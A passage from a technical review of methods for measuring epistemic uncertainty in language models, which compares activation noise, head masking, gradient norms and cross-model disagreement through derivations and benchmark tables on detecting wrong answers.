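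The entropy that remains after adding the made-up answers to the input, 0.471 nats in this case, is an upper bound on aleatoric uncertainty. In theory every choice of extra input gives a valid bound, so the program searches for the one that leaves the least entropy. But if the entropies are noisy estimates, the lowest of many is likely to be too low, and the lower bound on epistemic uncertainty can then exceed the true value.

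The theory also requires that the order of the examples makes no difference and that the made-up answers leave the prediction unchanged on average. Language models often violate these conditions. Jayasekera and colleagues therefore average the predictions over shuffled orders of the examples and reject extra inputs that shift the average prediction too far. The conditions then hold only approximately, so the bound is also approximate.

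## What the spread measures and what it leaves out

When activation noise is small, the MI at a single token depends on how much the noise changes the scores of the possible tokens and on how the model divides its probability among them. Neither directly measures what the training data contained.

### Small noise and local sensitivity

A model first calculates a score for each token, called a logit. It then exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the probabilities p. Suppose a program adds Gaussian noise ε at one layer, with mean zero and variance s² in each coordinate. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each activation. For small noise, the change in the logits is:

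δ ≈ Jε

The change in the probabilities is then approximately Fδ, where:

F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Substituting Fδ into the earlier approximation for MI, which is half the sum of each token's variance divided by its average probability, gives:

MI ≈ ½ E[Σ (Fδ)ᵢ² / pᵢ] = ½ E[δᵀFδ] = ½ E[εᵀJᵀFJε]

The coordinates of ε are independent and have variance s², so only the diagonal entries of JᵀFJ remain after averaging. Their sum is the trace:

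MI ≈ ½ s² tr(JᵀFJ)

The quantity δᵀFδ is the variance of the logit changes across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. Noise that raises every logit equally adds nothing to MI, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Liu and colleagues use noise with a positive mean, so J and F should be computed after the constant shift, with s² = α²/12. They also add noise at several layers and at every token position, so J has to include the combined effect of all these additions.

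The same derivation applies to BALD when the posterior is narrow. Let Σ be the posterior covariance of the parameters, and let J now contain the rates at which the logits change with the parameters. Then:

BALD ≈ ½ tr(F J Σ Jᵀ)

The matrix F is the Fisher information of the prediction, a standard measure of how much a distribution changes when its parameters change. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) uses it to develop a range of approximations to BALD, and shows that several ways of choosing training examples, including some that use only gradient lengths, approximate the same mutual information.

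The training data enter the two formulas differently. In BALD, the data determine Σ, which shrinks in the directions they constrain. With fixed-size activation noise, s² does not depend on the data, so the data can affect MI only through the trained weights, which determine J and F.

Linear regression shows how much this matters. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, use it to explain how epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data. Take the simplest version, y = θx plus random noise of variance 1, with a prior on θ of mean 0 and variance 1. After N training points at x = 1, the posterior variance of θ is 1/(1 + N), so the epistemic variance of a prediction at x is x²/(1 + N). Adding noise of variance s² to x instead gives a variance of θ²s². With θ estimated as 2 and s = 0.1, the results are:

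| Training points | New input x | Variance from the posterior | Variance from the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 99 | 10 | 1 | 0.04 |

A linear model is equally sensitive at every input, so the noise gives the same variance everywhere. A transformer is not linear, so J and F vary between inputs and the spread can vary with them. Training may make the network less sensitive around familiar inputs, which would give unfamiliar ones higher scores, but the method does not guarantee this. GAPA does not rely on this effect because it makes the variance itself grow with distance from stored activations.

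### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

With only two possible answers, the formula reduces to one logit difference d. If p is the probability of the first answer, then:

MI ≈ ½ p(1 − p) Var(d)

Suppose the noise gives d a standard deviation of 0.5. The small-noise approximation then gives an MI of about 0.031 nats at p = 0.5 and about 0.0012 nats at p = 0.99, which is one twenty-fifth as much, even though the noise changes the logits by the same amount. Calculating MI without the approximation gives 0.029 and 0.0014, so the approximation doesn't cause the gap. The cause is saturation: probabilities near 0 or 1 barely change when the logits do.

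This can put the two English Civil War prompts in the wrong order. Suppose the model gives the Parliamentarians a probability of 0.99 on the skirmish prompt, which is a confident error, and splits evenly on the factions prompt, which is correct. If the noise has the same effect on d on both prompts, the skirmish prompt scores 0.0012 and the factions prompt scores 0.031, even though the model is missing knowledge only on the skirmish prompt.

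An unfamiliar input can still get a high score if the network is much more sensitive at that input. Without the small-noise approximation, the skirmish would get the same score as the factions if the standard deviation of d were about three times as large, at 1.6. So a modest increase in sensitivity on unfamiliar inputs would not be enough to flag a confident error.

Greedy decoding makes saturation worse. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to a logit difference of 4.6. If the noise in that difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, a draw has to be more than nine standard deviations from the mean to change the answer, so in practice every draw gives the same answer. Even with a standard deviation of 1.6, only about 0.2% of draws would change it, and ten draws would nearly always agree.

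The factor p(1 − p) also means that MI partly overlaps with ordinary entropy, since both are highest for an even split. On GSM8K, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between the answer entropy from noise alone and that from sampling alone. They interpret this to mean that the two are complementary. Some of the overlap is expected from the formula, because both noise and sampling can easily change close decisions.

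Recording the variance of d as well as MI is one way to separate the effects. If unfamiliar inputs raise Var(d) but not MI, the network is responding to the shift and saturation is keeping MI from rising. If they raise neither, changing the formula will not help.

### Does the noise represent a posterior?

Liu and colleagues present their noise distribution as a substitute for the posterior, which they cannot calculate. They argue that models close to the trained one should still explain the training data well, while varying enough to cover other plausible models. This claim depends on the noise distribution's centre, shape and width.

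A standard justification for centring the distribution on the trained weights is that training with a penalty on large weights is equivalent to finding the most probable parameters under a corresponding prior (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*). Liu and colleagues' positive noise moves the average away from those parameters, though their zero-centred version does not.

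The most probable parameters are only one point in the posterior. Separate training runs reach different solutions, and sampling noise around one solution misses the others. Rosso and colleagues point out that swapping hidden units or attention heads changes the parameter values but leaves the function exactly the same. Different solutions therefore matter for the spread only if they make different predictions, as separately trained language models do.

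The shape of the noise is harder to defend as an approximation to a posterior, which is narrow in directions where a change would worsen the fit to the training data and wide in the others. Liu and colleagues use noise with the same width in every coordinate. All the chosen layers also share one noise vector, so Llama-2-7B, with about seven billion parameters, varies along only 4,096 directions.

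Rosso and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, under fairly simple conditions, randomness in a subset of the parameters is enough to represent any predictive distribution, so varying a few parameters is not necessarily a defect. But this result shows only that a suitable distribution over the subset exists. Finding it still requires the training data, which activation noise does not use.

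The width is the weakest part of the claim, because the researchers tune it to detect wrong answers better. Given a prior and training data, a model has only one posterior, and its width can't depend on the test questions. Yet the researchers' α for Mistral-7B-Instruct is seven times as large on CSQA as on TriviaQA, which multiplies MI by 49 in the small-noise formula.

Liu and colleagues show that the altered models remain usable. Accuracy on GSM8K was 23.64% without noise and 24.09% with noise at α = 0.07. This check is necessary because models that had lost much of their accuracy would not be plausible explanations of the training data, but it does not show that the noise produces models in proportion to their posterior probability.

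They also argue that posteriors narrow as training data grow, so narrow noise should be a reasonable substitute for the posterior of a model trained on so much text. This supports using small noise but does not establish how small it should be. The posterior also does not narrow equally for every question. A huge training set can contain ample evidence about the names of the factions but nothing about the skirmish, and a measure of epistemic uncertainty needs to detect that difference.

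### Osband's objection to dropout

Gal and Ghahramani interpret dropout as an approximation to the posterior. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread from a fixed dropout rate need not shrink as data accumulate. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) states the problem as a lemma. If training minimises the average loss over the examples and dropout masks, plus a penalty that depends only on the weights, then duplicating every example leaves the objective unchanged. The best weights and the spread of their predictions therefore stay the same.

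Repeated observations reduce a Bayesian learner's epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads. After one head and one tail, BALD for the next toss is 0.110 nats. After a thousand of each, it is about 0.00025 nats. A dropout model that satisfies the lemma's conditions, however, has the same spread in both cases, because the average loss is the same.

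The paper that presents the lemma calls it "somewhat contrived", since real training sets seldom grow by exact duplication. But its point applies at least as directly to activation noise, because duplicating the examples leaves the trained weights unchanged and α is set separately from training.

*Deep Insights*, a chapter on the theory of dropout, proves that in linear regression, if the dropout rate is optimised along with the weights, the best rate goes to zero as the data grow without limit, so the spread vanishes, as it should. The approach was less reliable in the chapter's neural network experiments, where one setting led the objective to favour a dropout rate of 50% although the model predicted test data better without dropout. Osband and colleagues accept that tuning the rate to the data improves the approximation, but note that there is no guarantee of how quickly it converges.

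New data can also reduce the spread at a fixed dropout rate by changing the weights. Rosso and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to add numbers modulo 97, using between 5% and 90% of the possible problems and a dropout rate of 10%. MI fell as the training set grew, following a power law after long training, apart from a slight rise at the largest size. This doesn't contradict the lemma, which concerns duplicated examples, but it suggests that a network can learn to give stable answers even though the noise stays the same size.

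Another reply is that detecting errors only requires ranking the inputs well, not having an accurate posterior. Doubling s² doubles the approximate MI of every input, so the AUROC doesn't change. The scores are hard to interpret as amounts of uncertainty because they don't reflect whether the training set was duplicated. But all the test inputs go through the same trained model, so this problem doesn't by itself change the order of the scores.

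The shape of the noise can still change the ranking. Grünefeld and colleagues tested a related simplification, replacing the posterior covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the variance of a prediction into its squared gradient norm. They trained a text classifier on 20 newsgroups and compared the identity matrix with a covariance calculated from all the topics. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.979. Covariances calculated from only one group of topics had lower correlations, from 0.920 to 0.962, because their scores were too low on the topics they covered.

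This supports the reply, since a simple covariance ranked inputs better than one calculated from unrepresentative data. But on small artificial problems where Grünefeld and colleagues could sample from the posterior, the rank correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Activation noise could also produce a quite different ranking, because it covers only the directions that one vector can reach, while their identity matrix covers every parameter in the network.

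*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) makes the more general claim that MI works as long as the training procedure responds to new data in an approximately Bayesian way. This condition is much weaker than requiring the exact posterior, but it concerns how the sampled models are trained, and activation noise samples models without training them.

Liu and colleagues also describe their sampling as a kind of "sensitivity analysis", in which consistent answers under noise count as evidence of knowledge. This description fits the small-noise formula without requiring a posterior, but it needs evidence that answers sensitive to the noise are more often wrong.

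### Visible and invisible uncertainty

Even an exact posterior would leave out part of a model's missing knowledge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show this by splitting the average loss of an ensemble's members. They first subtract the irreducible loss, which remains even for a perfect predictor. The rest splits into:

Average reducible loss = spread + reducible loss of the pooled prediction

The spread is the loss that pooling removes. It is called the visible part of the loss because comparing the members reveals it. The rest is invisible because the members' disagreement doesn't show how large it is.

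The skirmish prompt has no irreducible loss, since the Royalists won. With two models and geometric pooling, the split in nats is:

| Probabilities for the Royalists | Average reducible loss | Visible | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.204 | 0.511 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 4.605 | 0 | 4.605 |

Some errors that the spread does not show come from the architecture. If no setting of the parameters gives the right prediction, every model in the posterior is wrong, and more training data will not make the models disagree. Bayesian methods for neural networks usually keep the architecture fixed, so they cannot represent the possibility that a larger network would do better.

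Other gaps lie outside the model altogether. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose a broader definition, in which epistemic uncertainty is whatever an available experiment could reduce. The experiment might be asking the user a question or looking up a document. They measure the benefit of extra context C for a question x as:

H(Y | x) − E_C H(Y | x, C)

This resembles BALD, but with the context in place of the parameters. If a country's prime minister has changed since training, all the noise draws may give the old name, because small changes to the weights can't supply a fact that was missing from the training data. MI is then close to zero, although a recent news article would correct the answer.

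The split into visible and invisible parts also applies to noise draws, but it describes the altered models rather than the original. Suppose the trained model correctly gives each side 0.5 on the factions prompt, and two noise draws change this to 0.6 and 0.4. The altered models have an average reducible loss of 0.020 nats, all of it visible, and pooling them restores the original prediction. The spread here measures only the error that the noise added. Comparing the pooled loss with the trained model's loss would help identify such cases.

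### Disagreement between separately trained models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how the visible part changes with model size. They made 72 comparisons between public language models and also trained a set of smaller models to predict text one byte at a time. Some of the public models differed only in their random seeds, while others came from different releases, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. To limit overlap with the training data, they tested the public models on text collected from the web in August 2026.

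Disagreement fell as a power of the number of parameters N:

Spread ∝ N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20

Ensembles of models with ten times as many parameters disagree 63% to 83% as much. The part of what the models have yet to learn that disagreement doesn't capture fell faster, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33, so a tenfold increase in parameters leaves 47% to 68% of it. As models grow, their disagreement therefore shrinks but accounts for a larger share of what they have yet to learn.

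The growth of this share is less certain than the fall in disagreement. Calculating the share requires an estimate of the irreducible loss of natural text, which nobody can measure directly, and some estimates make the growth quite small. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also fitted a different pair of laws to the same data, with a power law for the total reducible loss instead of the invisible part. This pair fitted about as well, but at large enough sizes it implies that more than 100% of the loss is visible, so at least one of its laws must fail there.

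A separate check estimated the reducible loss for each passage instead of using a single estimate for all text. The estimate was the KL divergence from a large reference model's prediction. Among the larger public models, ensemble disagreement ranked passages by this estimate better than one model's entropy did. The reference model also makes errors, but the result is good evidence that disagreement between separately trained models contains information about missing knowledge.

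The amount of shared training strongly affects this disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a model part of the way, then continued from that point several times, with the remaining data in a different order each time. If b is the amount of training before the split and T is the total, the share of disagreement lost, relative to fully separate runs, is about:

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Runs that share half their training lose about 63% of the disagreement. Extending the law to runs that share 90% gives a loss of about 82%. Sharing even the first 10% removes about 31%, which means that much of the variety between models depends on the early part of training.

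LoRA adapters produced even less variety. When runs split after 62.5% of training, pairs of adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs in which all the weights continued to train. According to the fitted law, the fully trained pairs had already lost about 70% of the disagreement found between separate runs, which would leave the adapters with roughly 8% to 15% of that disagreement. Raising the adapters' rank, which gives them more freedom to change the model, helped only partly. Even with a rank equal to half the model's width, pairs of adapters disagreed less than half as much as the fully trained pairs.

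Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not test activation noise, so applying these results to it is an inference. The reason for caution still applies, because noise draws share the entire training run, including any errors learned during it. But the percentages don't transfer, because the law describes models that continue training after they split, whereas a programmer can make noise draws disagree as much as desired by increasing α.

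More disagreement is not necessarily more informative. In another experiment, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed ensemble members apart. The spread increased at every model size, but the members' own losses also rose, largely cancelling the benefit of pooling them. Increasing α could have the same drawback, since it can create disagreement by making each altered model worse.

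### Uncertainty collapse in larger models

Kirsch uses the term epistemic uncertainty collapse for cases where MI falls towards zero as models become larger or more complex. The clearest case is an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose half of all plausible models give the Royalists a 0.9 probability of winning the skirmish and half give them 0.1. The MI between single models is 0.368 nats. It falls to 0.184 nats if each member averages two randomly chosen models, and to 0.087 nats if each averages four. Averaging makes the members more alike without adding any evidence about who won.

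When each member of an ensemble is itself a group of models, comparing only the groups' average predictions misses the disagreement within each group. The mutual information (MI) of the whole collection equals the MI between groups plus the average MI within them. Kirsch demonstrated the effect with 24 image classifiers, first treating each one as a separate member and then combining them into ever larger groups. As the groups grew, the MI between them fell on images unlike the training set, and so did the AUROC for identifying those images. Some of the fall in MI occurred because only two groups remained at the end, and estimates from so few draws are too low.

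Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside a single wide network. Each layer combines the outputs of many units, which might act like an average over smaller models, so ensembles of wide networks would behave like ensembles of ensembles. In experiments with handwritten digits, MI fell as the networks became wider, while their accuracy stayed about the same. But the AUROC for separating digits from pictures of clothing improved slightly. A fixed MI threshold would therefore fail on the wider networks, even though ranking by MI still worked.

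Kirsch looked for hidden variety in one wide network by training ten masks, each selecting part of it, to keep the loss low and to differ from one another. The resulting models recovered much of the MI of a separately trained ensemble, but their entropy was worse than the original network's at identifying unfamiliar images. Kirsch considers this consistent with the explanation but not proof of it. The result is also only weak support for random noise or random head masks, because Kirsch's masks were selected using labelled data.

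Rosso and colleagues found that the effect of model size depends on the sampling method. They and Kirsch worked mostly with image classifiers, so the language model results in the table are the most relevant here:

| Change | Models and sampling method | Effect on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters | Language models from separate runs or releases (Ravanbakhsh and colleagues) | Falls slowly |
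| Wider layers | Ensembles of small digit classifiers (Kirsch) | Falls |
| More parameters | ResNet image classifiers, posterior approximation learned during training (Rosso and colleagues) | Rises |
| More parameters | ResNet image classifiers, dropout (Rosso and colleagues) | Little change |
| More parameters | Vision transformers, dropout (Rosso and colleagues) | Falls slowly |
| More training data | Small language models from separate runs (Ravanbakhsh and colleagues) | Little change after an early phase |
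| More training data | GPT-2 on modular arithmetic, dropout (Rosso and colleagues) | Falls |
| More fine-tuning data | Phi-2 with LoRA, Laplace approximation (Rosso and colleagues) | No clear change |

In simple models whose parameters the data can fully determine, epistemic uncertainty eventually falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is now the number of training examples. Rosso and colleagues found power laws for neural networks too, but the exponents varied unpredictably with the architecture and training settings. In one case, when they combined dropout with a training method that favours solutions where small weight changes have little effect on the loss, MI rose instead of falling as the training set grew.

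The Phi-2 experiment most closely resembles how people usually adapt language models. Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2 on different amounts of data from two question datasets, and its measured uncertainty stayed flat. They suggest that the fine-tuning sets were too small to make a difference after pretraining on so much data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues add that these measurements track only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty. The model may therefore have learned from fine-tuning even though its score stayed flat, and large errors may remain when a score falls.

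## Evidence on wrong answers

Most tests of activation noise measure whether it flags wrong answers on standard question sets, not whether it detects unfamiliar inputs. A score can reliably rank wrong answers above right ones on school mathematics without rising when the questions change topic or language. Most questions in these sets also have only one right answer, so even total entropy is a sign of missing knowledge. Success on them therefore does not show that a score separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

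### Activation noise on three question sets

Liu and colleagues tested six models of 2 to 13 billion parameters on 1,319 questions from GSM8K, 1,221 from CSQA and 18,669 from TriviaQA, without supplying any documents. For each question they drew ten answers at a temperature of 0.5, with and without noise, and used the entropy of the final answers as the score. The table gives the AUROC for wrong answers in percent, first without noise and then with it:

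| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 51.36 → 57.11 | 58.97 → 61.71 | 68.65 → 69.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 76.53 → 82.70 | 70.72 → 72.83 | 77.40 → 78.49 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.86 → 72.51 | 75.05 → 76.60 | 82.00 → 82.02 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 75.85 → 78.50 | 76.52 → 79.55 | 75.86 → 77.76 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 71.56 → 76.14 | 70.59 → 71.56 | 74.03 → 75.05 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 77.20 → 79.25 | 67.55 → 69.10 | 73.39 → 75.10 |

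The average gain from adding noise is 4.6 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on CSQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that noise helps more on the first two because the models reason in several steps before answering, so the effect of the noise accumulates. For Phi-3 on TriviaQA, where the gain is only 0.02 points, they suggest that the score without noise was already close to its ceiling.

The smaller gains are less certain than the published intervals suggest, because those intervals don't account for how results would vary with different questions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gets about 340 of the CSQA questions wrong. With that many errors, an AUROC near 71% has a standard error of about 1.7 points by a standard formula. Both conditions use the same questions, so the error in the difference is smaller, but a gain of one or two points on one model is still weak evidence. All 18 comparisons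 point the same way, which is more convincing. If the researchers also used these CSQA questions, which are the dataset's validation set, to choose the noise size α, the CSQA gains are somewhat inflated.

### Missing knowledge or better-spread samples?

Noise could improve detection by revealing disagreement between plausible models, or just by making the ten answers more varied than they are at a temperature of 0.5. If variety were all that mattered, raising the temperature should work just as well.

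Liu and colleagues varied the sampling temperature on GSM8K with Llama-2-7B-chat. Without noise, the AUROC stopped improving between temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0, but adding noise at 0.8 raised it further.

Noise therefore produces a kind of variety that temperature does not, at least for this model and dataset, but that variety may not be epistemic. Temperature changes each token's probabilities separately, whereas a fixed noise vector affects a whole chain of reasoning, so noise may just be better at exploring alternative solutions. Two controls missing from the published experiments would help to decide between these explanations. Redrawing the noise at every token would keep its size the same, but a single altered model would no longer generate the whole answer. Taking several answers from each noise draw would separate the mutual information (MI) from ordinary sampling randomness.

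The correlation of 0.58 between entropy from noise alone and entropy from sampling alone is also inconclusive. It leaves about two thirds of the variance in one score unexplained by the other, but some of that is due to chance, since each score comes from only ten answers. The right baseline would be the correlation between entropy scores from two independent sets of ten ordinary samples, which would also be imperfect.

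On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B-chat, adding noise also improved five scores other than answer entropy, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Semantic entropy, for example, rose from 75.70% to 77.21%. However, choosing a better score mattered more on this dataset than adding noise, since the length-normalized entropy of whole answers reached 79.28% without noise, while answer entropy reached only 75.05% with it.

### Changing the prompt as well

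Another way to vary the answers is to change the prompt while keeping its meaning. Liu and colleagues shuffled the worked examples that precede each question, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Change | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.53 | 70.72 | 77.40 |
| Shuffled examples | 76.10 | 72.07 | 78.33 |
| Noise | 82.70 | 72.83 | 78.49 |
| Both | 82.84 | 72.98 | 79.20 |

Adding shuffling to noise gained only 0.14 points on GSM8K, 0.15 on CSQA and 0.71 on TriviaQA. Shuffling alone achieved about two thirds of the gain from noise on CSQA and 85% on TriviaQA, but none on GSM8K. GSM8K is therefore the main evidence that a simpler method cannot replace noise.

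The two research groups disagree about what prompt changes measure. Liu and colleagues call it aleatoric uncertainty. Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, call it epistemic and use repeated answers to the same prompt for the aleatoric part. Their argument starts from an unknown true function f\* and a model f that approximates it, each with a single number as output. They consider small random changes to the input, of variance σ², in directions that leave f\* unchanged. For small σ, the variance of the model's output is:

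Var(f) / σ² ≈ ‖∇f‖² sin²θ

∇f is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the model's output changes fastest, and θ is the angle between that gradient and the gradient of f\*. If the two gradients point the same way, the model's output, like f\*, is unaffected by the irrelevant changes, and the variance is zero. Otherwise, the output varies with changes that should make no difference.

The order of worked examples does not affect the right answer, so if a model changes its answer when the order changes, the fault is in the model, which fits the epistemic reading better. But the formula also shows that the method misses constant errors. If f equals f\* plus 5, the gradients are identical and the variance is zero, although the model is wrong everywhere.

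This argument does not apply to activation noise. A person can check that a paraphrase keeps the meaning of a question, but nobody knows in advance which directions in activation space preserve it. Some noise samples may change the question's meaning as the model represents it, and different answers would then be appropriate.

### Head masking with and without a source text

Kim and colleagues designed their experiments to test the prediction that ASMI, their head-masking method, works for answers in a supplied text but not for facts recalled from training. They used three datasets with a text (CoQA, SQuAD and BabiQA) and TriviaQA without one, with four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), is 0 for withholding answers in a random order and 1 for a perfect order. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

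| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASMI, with the discount for near-synonyms | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Across the four models, ASMI matched or beat semantic entropy in ten of the twelve cases with a text, although it needs only one generated answer. The best ASMI variant was ahead of the best of 17 other scores, chosen separately for each case, in eight cases, but significantly in only three. It was significantly behind in the other four. On TriviaQA, that variant was significantly behind the best alternative for three of the four models. The probability of the answer, which takes almost no computation, was at least as good as ASMI for all four.

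TriviaQA differs from the other datasets in more than the missing text, so Kim and colleagues also ran SQuAD with its passages removed. ASMI trailed the answer's probability by 0.034 with the passages, which could be chance, and by 0.054 without them, which was statistically significant. They take this as confirmation, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because the two gaps differ by only 0.020 and their intervals overlap heavily. Removing the passages also made most answers wrong, which changes the ranking problem.

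Head masking could rank answers well only because its score tracks the model's ordinary confidence. The researchers therefore applied the test described earlier for SQuAD to all four datasets, removing the part of the score that ordinary confidence and entropy could predict. On two Qwen3 models, the AUROC of the remainder was between 0.54 and 0.60 in five of the six cases with a text, though one of those five fell to chance when the researchers redrew the masks. On TriviaQA, where there was no text, it was 0.495 and 0.511. Head masking therefore adds a little information about errors when there is a text.

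The extra information from ASMI is mostly about confident answers. Kim and colleagues selected the half of Qwen3-4B's answers with the highest probability, then withheld the half of those with the highest ASMI scores. The error rate fell from 16.0% to 5.6% on BabiQA and from 13.6% to 7.2% on CoQA. Withholding the same number by entropy lowered it to 9.2% and 10.8%. On TriviaQA, entropy did slightly better, with an error rate of 13.3% against 14.7% for ASMI. These percentages may be based on few errors. If each dataset had 1,000 questions, as in related analyses, 250 answers would remain, and the BabiQA results would be 14 errors with ASMI and 23 with entropy. Adding ASMI to a trained filter that covered all confidence levels made no measurable difference.

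A lack of disagreement doesn't explain the failure on TriviaQA. The researchers took the 200 tokens with the highest MI in each dataset and switched off the eight heads that mattered most for each token. This changed the predicted token in 63% of cases on TriviaQA and 43% on CoQA. The answers the model recalled for TriviaQA were at least as sensitive to the masks as its CoQA answers, but after allowing for ordinary confidence, that sensitivity didn't help identify wrong answers.

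The opposite failure occurred with Llama-2-7B on BabiQA. The masks barely changed its predictions, so the average MI was 0.002 nats for both right and wrong answers. ASMI had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 for the answer's probability. Near-zero scores throughout a dataset may indicate that the perturbation is too weak to measure anything, but the evidence for this is one case that the researchers examined afterwards.

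Kim and colleagues treat ASMI only as a measure of disagreement. They cite the objections to MI by Wimmer and colleagues and do not claim that ASMI separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Their experiments do not depend on a stronger interpretation of the score.

### A gradient instead of samples

It is possible to estimate sensitivity to weight noise without drawing any noise. Grünefeld and colleagues approximate the probability p of an answer near the trained parameters θ\* by a straight line:

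p(θ) ≈ p(θ\*) + gᵀ(θ − θ\*)

The gradient g records how fast p changes with each parameter. If Σ is the covariance of the parameters, the variance of the prediction is gᵀΣg. The researchers then assume that every parameter varies independently by the same amount, so Σ is σ² times the identity matrix:

Var(p) ≈ σ²‖g‖²

This is the variance that small, independent noise in every weight would produce. The score omits σ² because it is the same for all inputs and does not affect the ranking. Computing the score takes one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. For an answer of several tokens, the score uses the gradient of the average token probability. The method was 46 to 107 times faster than those it was compared with, not counting the time to generate the answer.

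They checked the estimate on problems small enough for Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws parameter settings from the posterior itself. The rank correlation between the estimate and the MCMC variance was 0.99 for a linear boundary between two classes, 0.68 for a checkerboard-like pattern and 0.44 for two concentric rings. On three problems with more classes, it was between 0.91 and 0.97. In a separate test, they trained models of increasing size on a two-class ring problem. The correlation was 0.97 with 12 parameters, fell as low as 0.66 at intermediate sizes and rose to 0.87 at about a million parameters.

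Grünefeld and colleagues argue that the approximation should keep improving with model size. Their largest test, at 67 million parameters, gave a rank correlation of 0.98, but the reference was a simpler approximation instead of MCMC. That reference also treats the parameters as independent, so close agreement is less surprising. The language models they later tested have at least a billion parameters.

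Those tests covered four models and two datasets. TriviaQA asks for facts, while TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. The aleatoric score in the table is p(1 − p), averaged over tokens, and P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct:

| Score | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
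|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (squared gradient) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |

On TriviaQA, the epistemic score did little better than guessing at detecting wrong answers. For Phi-4, its AUROC was 0.42, so right answers tended to have higher scores than wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, adding the epistemic score to the aleatoric score gave a small but statistically significant improvement. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that a model can assign equal confidence to correctly and wrongly memorized facts, and that epistemic uncertainty may be less useful for catching factual errors than researchers had assumed.

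There are two reasons not to generalize the TriviaQA result to all sampling methods. The first is saturation, which affects this score even more than MI. If an answer has probability p and log-odds d, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of d, so the squared gradient contains the factor p²(1 − p)². When d is equally sensitive, an answer at p = 0.99 scores about 640 times lower than one at p = 0.5, whereas its MI under small noise is only 25 times lower. A confident error therefore has almost no chance of a high score.

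Second, everything except P(True) did poorly in these experiments. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.56 on TriviaQA with a compressed version of Llama-2-7B, while Liu and colleagues measured 75.70% for the same kind of score with Llama-2-7B-chat. Differences in prompts, sampling and the marking of answers can all contribute to such a gap. P(True) is just as unstable. It was the best score on TriviaQA here, but in Kim and colleagues' experiments it had a PRR of only 0.30 with Qwen3-4B and −0.11 with Mistral-7B. Scores can therefore be compared safely only within one set of experiments.

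### Disagreement between different models

If a single model has memorized something false, small changes to it may all leave the error in place. A model from another developer might have learned the right answer, or a different wrong one. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (April 2026) uses this idea with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. It compares responses by the similarity of their meaning and defines three quantities:

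Aleatoric = 1 − average similarity among one model's own responses

Total = 1 − average similarity between its responses and those of all five models

Epistemic = total − aleatoric

Suppose the model under test always names the Parliamentarians on the skirmish prompt, one other model does the same, and the other three always name the Royalists. If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers have a similarity of 0, the aleatoric score is 0 and the total is 0.6, so the epistemic score is 0.6. On the factions prompt, if each of the five models splits its answers evenly between two options, the aleatoric score and the total are both 0.5, so the epistemic score is 0.

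The epistemic score flags confident errors, where a model's own samples barely vary, but it separates right from wrong answers less well as those samples become more varied. With both scores using ten responses per question, the total score had a higher average AUROC than the aleatoric score on all ten datasets. The difference was 0.15 on HotpotQA, where answers combine several facts, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on German–English translation. On short factual questions from SimpleQA, the total score's AUROC was 0.70 with GPT-4o and 0.58 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 0.59 and 0.53 for the aleatoric score.

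Disagreement between models is less useful on its own. When the researchers withheld answers by each score in turn, the epistemic score left more errors than the aleatoric score on seven of the ten datasets, while the total score left the fewest on all ten. The method works best when correct answers are similar. If each model consistently prefers a different valid answer or writes a different good summary, the epistemic score is high even though none of the answers is wrong.

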